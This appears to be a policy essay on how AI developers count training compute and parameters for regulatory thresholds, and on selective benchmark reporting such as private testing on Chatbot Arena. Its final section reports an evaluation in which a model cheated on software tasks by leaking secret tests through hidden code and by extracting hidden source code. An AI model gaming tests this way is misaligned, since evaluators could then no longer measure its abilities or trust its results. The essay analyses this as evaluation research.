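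Such an error could easily come from the utilisation figure. In 36 days, 10,000 H100 chips perform about 1.23 × 10^25 operations at 40% of their peak, but about 9.5 × 10^24 at 31%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models, so an inspector would find either figure plausible.

The margin allows for honest error, because a developer may have to estimate its compute before training ends. A company that has measured its utilisation at 40% can't honestly use 31%, and it has to document its assumptions. But where several defensible methods give different totals, it can submit the lowest. With a 30% margin, the true total could be above the threshold unless the reported total is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or less. The Commission could ask for a notification from that level upwards, but this would lower the threshold for developers whose estimates are exact.

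How developers count operations can affect a compute total more than measurement errors do. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the institute compiles its database, some developers report this step as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how chipmakers usually state performance. Counting it as one would halve a model's total, but the Commission's factor of six already assumes two.

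To save memory, developers sometimes delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission excludes this repeated work, which is reasonable because it doesn't make the model better. Hardware records include it, so a developer that calculates compute from them has to subtract it.

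The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Lower precision lets a chip do more operations per second, but Erben and colleagues report that it makes little difference to a model trained with the same number of operations. They are less sure about experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler steps. They suggest, based on energy use, that the factor of six could fall to 0.16 for these models, which would divide a developer's total by almost 40. Executive Order 14110 covered "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. If developers learn to train large models mainly with integers, the AI Act's wording will need to be reconsidered.

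### The experts' narrower count

Erben and colleagues would count less than the Commission does. In their view, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating text with a teacher model meets neither condition, because any other model could learn from the same text. They treat that text like text written by people. They acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, and the Commission followed that recital.

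Their second question means that much of the computing in reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and feedback, counts as training compute. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and updating the program's parameters on the result took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games were useful mainly for training that program at that stage. A developer that counted only the updates would report less than 1/500 of the total. Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts, so their post-training compute depends heavily on whether generating those attempts counts.

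Whether distillation counts can depend on what the teacher model produces. A teacher may write text, or it may give the student soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. Erben and colleagues count the computing behind soft labels but not the computing behind text. If the teacher in the invented project had used soft labels with the same amount of computing, the narrow count would also have come to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer close to the threshold would then have a reason to prefer text, even if soft labels taught the student better.

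Erben and colleagues would also not require developers to track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could omit 19% of it and report 9.7 × 10^24. They consider this tolerable because compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ tenfold in compute. Most models may differ that much, but a developer with a reason to game the threshold probably has a model within 20% of it.

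Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate training compute with each formula, and that the official total be the average of the two results. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the two figures differ. If the estimates were 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of average would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

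Compute is even harder to count when models are combined. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses them as parts of one larger model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest part's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way and would reconsider if anyone did. The Commission adds the compute of all the parts, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

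Erben and colleagues built on guidance in the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum would prefer thresholds tied more directly to capabilities, but accepts compute as a stand-in until these are ready. The guidance has industry support, but the Forum's members also have an interest in how regulators count compute. Erben and colleagues found that the guidance needed additions to cover what the AI Act calls "cumulative" compute.

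### Fine-tuning and reused models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how developers could gain capability without crossing a threshold, based on the law at the end of 2024. A developer could train a model below the threshold and then use a large amount of compute to fine-tune it on general data. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have counted it only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations.

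European and Californian law now close the loophole of leaving fine-tuning out of a model's training compute. The European Commission counts fine-tuning as part of the same model's development, and California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original training run.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Regulators could hardly keep track of all fine-tuning, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the 15% rule would create a second threshold for developers to stay under. A developer could pre-train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 14%, and reach a total of 1.13 × 10^26, and the model would still count as below the American threshold.

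The 15% figure also has a weak basis. It comes from a calculation, using the Chinchilla scaling law, that 15% more compute would lower a model's loss by 2%, which was considered the smallest detectable change. But the exponent in that calculation applies only to the reducible part of the loss. By the fit in the previous section, 15% more compute would lower the total loss of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by only about 0.1%.

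Reusing an existing model is a more serious problem. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss kickstarting, in which the student may surpass its teacher, and reincarnation, in which developers reuse what a model learned in earlier reinforcement learning. They estimate that such methods can save up to about 90% of the compute, but the evidence is mixed. One kickstarted program matched a program trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. However, some of their examples compare model sizes instead of compute, and the results for kickstarting and reincarnation come from reinforcement learning, not from pre-training language models. In the experiment they plot on distilled language models, the best students saved 60%.

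They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the threshold and never markets, but uses to train a student that stays below it. The invented project follows this pattern. The Commission's Guidelines count the compute spent generating the teacher's text, but not the compute spent training the teacher, which is 15 times larger. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the European market, so a developer may have none for a teacher it keeps in-house.

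Training a teacher just to get one student under the threshold would usually be wasteful. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study of how best to divide compute between teacher and student, found that ordinary training generally works better than distillation when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student. It also found that distillation works better, up to a point, when the teacher already exists or serves many students. A large AI company often has a strong model already and sells several smaller ones, so distillation may make commercial sense even without a threshold.

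Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. Either rule would cover the student in the invented project. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, took a similar approach. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

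A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The Commission counts the compute behind the original parameters, so a developer can't reset the total to zero, but it can still keep the saving. If enlarging a model halves the compute required, a model that would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs only 9 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models too, but a separate threshold for each efficient technique would give developers more classifications to dispute.

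| Work that improves the model | Commission | Erben and colleagues | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Text from a private teacher | Counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training that teacher | Not counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training reused parameters | Counted | Counted, but often only the largest model | Counted for material changes to an earlier model |
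| Failed runs | Not counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In a well-known case, many commentators mistook the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model for the cost of developing it. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments.

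DeepSeek also used an early version of its reasoning model R1 to write some of V3's training data, and its cost table has no separate entry for this. In September 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that turning V3's base model into R1 had cost a further $294,000, about 5% of the figure for V3.

V3 also shows that the two formulas can give very different results. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the design formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 2.788 million GPU-hours would allow 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the design formula's figure implies 33% utilisation. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip is twice as fast. An outsider who used the 8-bit peak and assumed 40% utilisation would get 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the design formula's figure.

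Counts of training compute normally leave out experiments, which are often the larger part of the work. Epoch AI examined spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took a small share of each company's research and development compute. Companies at the frontier have to test many ideas at scale to find which work. Those further behind can learn from publications and rumours, or train on data that the leaders' models generate. Counting all experiments would therefore tend to raise the leaders' totals most, even when a follower had built an equally capable model.

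### Reasons to count less

Experiments rarely benefit only one model. A failed test of a new training method may help a company with every model it builds over the next three years, and no one could say how much of the test's compute to count toward each. The Commission avoids this problem by not counting compute for research that helps a model only through what people learn from it.

The necessary records may not exist either. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model doesn't know how many operations were used to generate it. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for bought text, so the buyer would have to guess. Erben and colleagues give this as a reason to leave synthetic data out of the count. They argue that developers that generate text themselves shouldn't face a stricter count than those that buy it.

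A wide count may also count the same work repeatedly. If the teacher in the invented project trained five students, adding its 3 × 10^25 FLOP to each would add 1.5 × 10^26 in total for work done once. Dividing the teacher's compute equally would add 6 × 10^24 to each student, bringing the one in the example to 1.55 × 10^25. With 100 students, each share would be only 3 × 10^23, and the same student would be back under the threshold at 9.8 × 10^24. Repeated counting matters less here than it would in a company's accounts, because the threshold is meant to indicate what one model can do, not how much computing the industry uses. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much a teacher's compute contributes to a student's abilities.

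If evaluations counted toward training compute, a developer near the threshold could stay below it by testing less, so the Commission is right to leave them out. Safety training, unlike evaluation, changes the model. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting it, since the same training often makes a model more capable and developers could label other work as safety. Counting it adds very little to a developer's total. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model to give answers that people prefer, and the last step of that process took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Even a developer at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the threshold after adding that.

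These are good reasons for leaving some compute out of the total that triggers duties, but not for keeping it secret. The Commission could ask developers to report separately the compute used for teacher models and large failed runs. If a model declared at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP had learned from one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would then know and could consider designating the declared model.

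### Applying the five questions

Crossing the threshold adds the same burden whichever way a developer counts compute, so the counting rules matter most to developers whose totals are above the threshold under one method and below it under another. In the invented project, only the project-wide count would trigger the European duties. The Commission's count puts the developer 5% below the threshold, close enough for the margin of error to matter.

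A developer can also control its position relative to a threshold more precisely through accounting than by shrinking a training run. It has to set the size of a run when it reserves the chips, but it can decide later whether to classify nine batches of text as failures, or whether to publish the data.

With the partial exception of distillation, none of these decisions makes the model weaker. A distilled student is usually less capable than its teacher, though it may be more capable than its own declared compute suggests. The check for models that perform too well for their compute could flag such a student, but the developer might have a lawful explanation.

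French firms reported 49 employees by leaving people off a form. A developer can similarly leave computations out of its training compute total, because whether a computation counts under the Commission's list depends on its purpose, which the developer knows better than anyone else. The Guidelines settle many of the obvious cases. The remaining disputes are mostly about whether a computation contributed to the final model or only taught the staff something.

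Outsiders can check a developer's total compute more easily than how it was divided among different uses. Cloud bills and chip logs show how long the hardware ran, and Erben and colleagues regard hardware estimates as a natural upper limit on the compute a developer can have used. But these records don't show whether a run was training, a failed experiment or a teacher model generating text. A project-wide count would be easier to compare with the records, but the developer would have to define where each project begins and ends, and it could assign the teacher model that used the most compute to another project.

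## Parameter counts and sparse models

The design formula for training compute multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens, but a sparse model has both a total and an active parameter count. For DeepSeek's V3, the formula gives a result well above 10^25 FLOP with the total count and well below it with the active count.

### How a sparse model picks its experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the text before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces the single feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the next token may go to different experts. The layer then adds up the chosen experts'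 outputs, weighted by score.

V3 has experts in 58 of its 61 layers. Each of these layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token (DeepSeek, 2024). A token therefore passes through nine of a layer's 257 experts. Without correction, a router may send most tokens to the same few experts, so during training DeepSeek repeatedly lowered the ranking of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

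*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists V3's parameters layer by layer. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Adding up the layers gives both the total and the active parameter counts.

| Part of V3 | Parameters stored | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
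| Everything else | 14.6 billion | 14.6 billion |
| **Total** | **671 billion** | **37.6 billion** |

DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters. That figure fits if it excludes the table that converts input tokens into numbers, which holds 0.9 billion parameters and is used only for lookups.

### Which count belongs in the compute formula

A parameter costs compute only when the model uses it, so the formula needs the active count, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains. An expert that the router passes over does no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the two counts give

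6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is a third of the European threshold, and the second is six times the threshold. The first is correct under a rule about compute, because the rule concerns the operations that the chips performed. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also uses six times active parameters times tokens as a good estimate for sparse models. DeepSeek's chip records also support the first figure. Even at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, its chips could have performed only about 2 × 10^25 operations in the hours DeepSeek reported.

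The European Commission's guidelines give a formula that uses total parameters, but only for "some dense" language models. Dense models use every parameter on every token. For other models, a developer counts the operations in each pass, which depend on the number of active parameters. A developer that reports 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model like V3 is therefore following the rule.

Sparsity does change how much ability a developer gets for its compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models, V3 scored higher on most, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (87.1 to 84.4), and MATH, a set of competition problems (61.6 to 49.0). Llama did better on a few, including reading comprehension. The European threshold covers Llama but not V3.

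V3 also had newer training methods and different data, so sparsity explains only part of this. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and used the results to design a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. They trained it on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. They also found that the advantage grows with the compute budget. If the advantage were still sevenfold near the European threshold, a sparse model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would match a dense one trained with 6.3 × 10^25.

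Developers would want the compute savings from sparse designs even without any law. These designs are now standard among leading models, so their main effect is to lower the compute needed for a given ability across the industry.

### Where rules mention parameters

Developers have room to choose between total and active counts under rules that refer to parameters directly. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required a "dual-use foundation model" to contain, among other things, "at least tens of billions of parameters". The order did not specify whether this meant total or active parameters. The word "contain" suggests the total, since a model contains its idle experts too, but a lawyer could have argued for the active count on the ground that it better reflects the computing behind each answer. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, would have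 met the condition under the total count but not under the active count.

This made little difference in practice, because a general model that small would have been far below the compute threshold for the order's reporting duties.

Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, an introductory paragraph that explains the law, describes models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. It doesn't specify whether this means total or active parameters. The Commission turned this into its threshold of 10^23 FLOP after looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, and two of them show how loosely size and compute are connected. One has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Of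 these two, only the first meets the compute threshold, and only the second would meet a threshold of a billion parameters.

The recital's figure of a billion parameters is more ambiguous for sparse models, because it could refer to total or active parameters. Ant Group's test model has 17 billion total parameters but fewer than a billion active ones. Training it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the Commission's threshold. Because the Commission now uses compute, the ambiguity matters much less than it would have if a billion parameters had become the test.

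Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model as carrying systemic risk, starting with the number of parameters. Here, too, the text doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. But it sets no parameter threshold for a developer to stay under, and the list also includes other factors, such as training data, compute and test results. The Commission can also ask for both counts.

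### How developers describe size

Developers present these counts in several ways.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | What the name shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Neither |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | Total, then active |
| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 48 billion | 3 billion | Total, then active |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | Total, then active |
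| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1 billion | Active, then total |
| Gemma 3n E4B | about 8 billion | Not a mixture of experts | An "effective" 4 billion |

The most common style puts the total parameter count first and marks the active count with an A. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) suggests a practical reason for giving both. The total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count affects how much each answer costs.

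Google's Gemma 3n, a family of models released in 2025 for phones and laptops, uses a third kind of count. The E in the model names E2B and E4B stands for "effective". The two models have about 5 and 8 billion parameters, but software can keep some of these outside the device's fastest memory, so the models take up about as much of that memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion. The effective count is useful for judging whether a model will fit on a phone, but it would be a poor measure for a law because it depends on how the software runs the model.

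Other "effective" parameter counts are meant to reflect a model's ability. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) multiplies the experts' parameters by the square root of the share of experts in use. V3 uses eight of 256 routed experts, and the square root of 8/256 is about 0.18, which gives V3 roughly 133 billion effective parameters. The paper justifies the square root by intuition rather than measurement.

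The active parameter count also depends on whether it includes the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. One small model in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has 297 million total parameters and 108 million active ones, about 82 million of which belong to these tables. Liew and colleagues leave such tables out of their counts, which would give the same model about 26 million active parameters. The tables' share shrinks as models grow. In V3 the two tables hold 1.9 billion parameters, about 5% of the active count.

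These labelling choices all have ordinary commercial or scientific explanations. Neither the EU nor the American states discussed here attach duties to a parameter count alone, so choosing the smaller number does not currently exempt a developer from any duty. That would change if a legislature passed a law covering "models above 100 billion parameters" without defining how to count them. V3 would then be above the threshold by its total count and by the square-root rule, but below it by its active count.

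### Which count predicts ability better

Regulators who had to pick one parameter count would want the one that best tracks what a model can do. Based on the evidence, that is the total count for general performance, but reasoning is an important exception.

Several studies hold training compute fixed and vary how sparse the model is. Abnar and colleagues at Apple found that sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity rose, the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones, which left compute to train on more text. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. In their fit, loss kept falling as sparsity rose, through the sparsest designs they covered, which used less than 2% of their parameters for each token.

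Hardware sets a limit before that. Experts sit on different chips, and moving tokens between them wastes computing time. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that, on a small cluster running for five days, designs with more than 96% of their parameters idle would use the chips too inefficiently to finish the planned training. V3, at about 94%, is just under that limit, though the limit depends on the cluster.

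Liew and colleagues trained sparse models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and compared how well total and active parameter counts explained the variation in loss. Total parameters alone explained 93% of it, and active parameters alone explained 64%. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute rose roughly with the active count. Among these models, compute was therefore also a worse predictor than total size. Adding the ratio of all experts to active ones raised the figures to 98% for total parameters and 94% for active parameters, so it would matter little which count a regulator started with if it had both.

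But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and some abilities depend on the number of active parameters. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it helped only up to a point, after which scores could get worse even as loss continued to fall. Models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics than other models with the same loss. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computing time per answer removed the pattern.

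Abnar and colleagues similarly found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with equal loss. They suspect the sparser models do too little computation per token, and found that letting models write out their reasoning helped sparse ones more than dense ones.

This matters for regulation because different dangers may depend on different parameter counts. Recalling obscure facts about pathogens is closer to answering TriviaQA questions, while planning an attack on a computer network is closer to solving a reasoning problem. The analogy is loose, since the evidence comes from small models answering trivia and school mathematics questions, but it is a reason to distrust any single measure of size.

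Other work supports using both total and active parameter counts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a formula in which loss depends on each count separately. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests how well a simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. In this test, two sparse models that could be compared with dense relatives behaved like dense models with somewhat fewer parameters than the sparse models had in total.

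By contrast, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's error that depends mainly on the active parameter count and only logarithmically on the number of experts. Extra experts could still make a model much better than the bound guarantees, and in the experiments they do.

The largest models in these experiments are far smaller than V3, and Liew and colleagues name scale as their main limitation. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither count alone reliably predicts performance, which is probably the safest assumption for a regulator.

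### What quantisation changes

Developers and users often shrink a trained model by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 335 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing the parameters alone on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which are common in data centres, would take 17 chips at 16 bits but only five at 4 bits.

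Rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits leaves both parameter counts and the training compute unchanged. It usually slightly changes what the model can do, because rounding loses information, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls.

A developer could therefore use quantisation to get around a rule that measured size in gigabytes, but not one that counted parameters. An inspector would still need to count carefully, because software sometimes packs eight 4-bit parameters into one 32-bit number, and a tool that counted the stored numbers would report an eighth of the real total. Quantising an openly released model can also raise the risk, because more people can afford the hardware to run it, but the parameter count would stay the same.

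### Parameter counts and the five questions

Parameter counts currently carry little regulatory burden. Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, a compute threshold is now used instead of the parameter count in recital 98, and Annex XIII sets no parameter threshold. Developers would have a reason to game a parameter count only if a new rule used one.

Developers could control precisely where a model falls relative to a parameter threshold. Engineers choose the number of layers, their width and the number of experts before training starts, and can calculate the parameter count from those choices. Training compute is harder to set exactly in advance because a run may stop early or need extra steps.

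How much ability a developer gives up to stay under a parameter limit depends on which parameters are counted. Under a limit on active parameters, a developer would lose very little ability, because it could keep the active count down and add experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that each additional expert takes more memory but adds almost no compute. A limit on total parameters would sacrifice more ability. It would push developers towards denser models, which need more compute to reach the same loss, so it would discourage an efficient design without making models much safer. Developers could also make up for a smaller model with more training text, as the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's list suggests. A compute threshold is harder to game this way because compute rises with the amount of text as well as the size of the model.

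If the law left "parameters" undefined, a developer could change a model's reported size without changing the model. V3 could be reported as having 671, 133 or 37 billion parameters, and even the 671 billion figure excludes a module that DeepSeek used in training and that users can discard. A legislature can close most of this gap with one sentence that defines the count and says whether it includes the token tables and any such modules. Reporting both counts would take the developer no extra work, since it already knows them.

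Anyone can check an open model's count by downloading the parameters and adding them up, as in the layer-by-layer tally of V3. For a closed model, outsiders have only hints, such as the speed and price of its answers, which depend more on the active count than on the total. An inspector with access to the developer's files could determine the total in minutes, and the active count soon after by reading how many experts the router selects. Parameter count is the easiest indicator discussed here to verify with that access, but the developers of the most advanced models mostly keep those files private.

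## Choosing which capability results to report

An AI developer usually wants high test scores, because buyers and investors use them to compare models. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it may want a low score. A low score helps it contest the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, and can keep the model below a safety level in its own policy. For both kinds of test, the developer usually decides which version of the model to test and which results to publish.

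The two incentives can apply to the same ability. A model that writes software well is probably also good at finding flaws in it, so a developer may want to advertise a high coding score and report a low hacking score. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to ask how the developer ran each test.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model, each with an even chance of getting any of 100 test questions right. The average score is 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points. By luck alone, the best of the 27 will typically score about two standard deviations above the average, or 60, and the worst about 40. The developer could show customers the 60 and a regulator the 40 without falsifying either score.

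In practice, versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured correlations between the scores of related models. The table applies two of these correlations to the invented test.

| Versions tested | Points gained by luck, unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.90 |
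|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 8.3 | 3.6 |

Across five versions of a small Qwen model, the correlation was about 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the benchmark scores. Averaging gives a short benchmark as much weight as a long one, so luck on a mathematics benchmark with 1,319 questions affected the average far more than luck on a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042. The versions also agreed much less on the mathematics. Leaderboards often average scores this way, and an auditor who applied the pooled correlation to such an average would make too little allowance for luck.

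Outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries would make chance a plausible explanation for a published lead. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, one lead lost its statistical support if the developer had tried as few as three versions, while another kept its support under every adjustment they show. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were small enough to be due to chance even if nobody had hidden anything.

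### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Yang and Chen took the number 27 from a real case. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matches, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

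Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these matches in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In matches they collected from the site in early 2025, they found ten unnamed models from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Developers could withdraw these private models without publishing their scores. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

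The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a developer that enters its own models on the site. They used this access to enter the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, and it is why publishing only the higher score would mislead. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The figures are compatible because luck matters less with more votes, and the wide margins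 in Cohere's experiment suggest it had fewer.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena also distinguishes luck from real differences in quality, and argues that if one of the 27 versions really is better, helping the developer find it is part of a benchmark's job.

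That is a fair defence, provided the developer releases the version it tested. The same distinction applies to dangerous abilities. Picking the version with the lowest hacking score reduces the risk only if that version is really the worst at hacking, rather than one that scored badly by chance. Readers can't tell which happened from a single published score.

Private testing also gives developers users' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

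### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena for an "experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version that the public could download was different. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the tested version to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to the news site The Decoder.

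It's unclear whether Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. If he is right, no single model had all the abilities Meta advertised.

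LMArena later changed its rules. Under a policy it published in September 2025, a model that developers tested privately before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but many people will have read about the launch score by then. Developers may still test several versions privately, and LMArena still lists only the models that become public. Willison had criticized LMArena's first replies for not addressing this, because a developer that can hide its failures has a reason to enter as many versions as it can.

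### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

A tester can also get very different results from the same version of a model by changing the scoring rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to complete it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools.

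METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
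| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's usual method measures how well the model does the task it was set, but it may understate what the model could do if it stopped cheating. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, though breaking out of a test's restrictions is also a skill that might worry a regulator. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it is less neutral than it seems. If a law imposed duties at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two.

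METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

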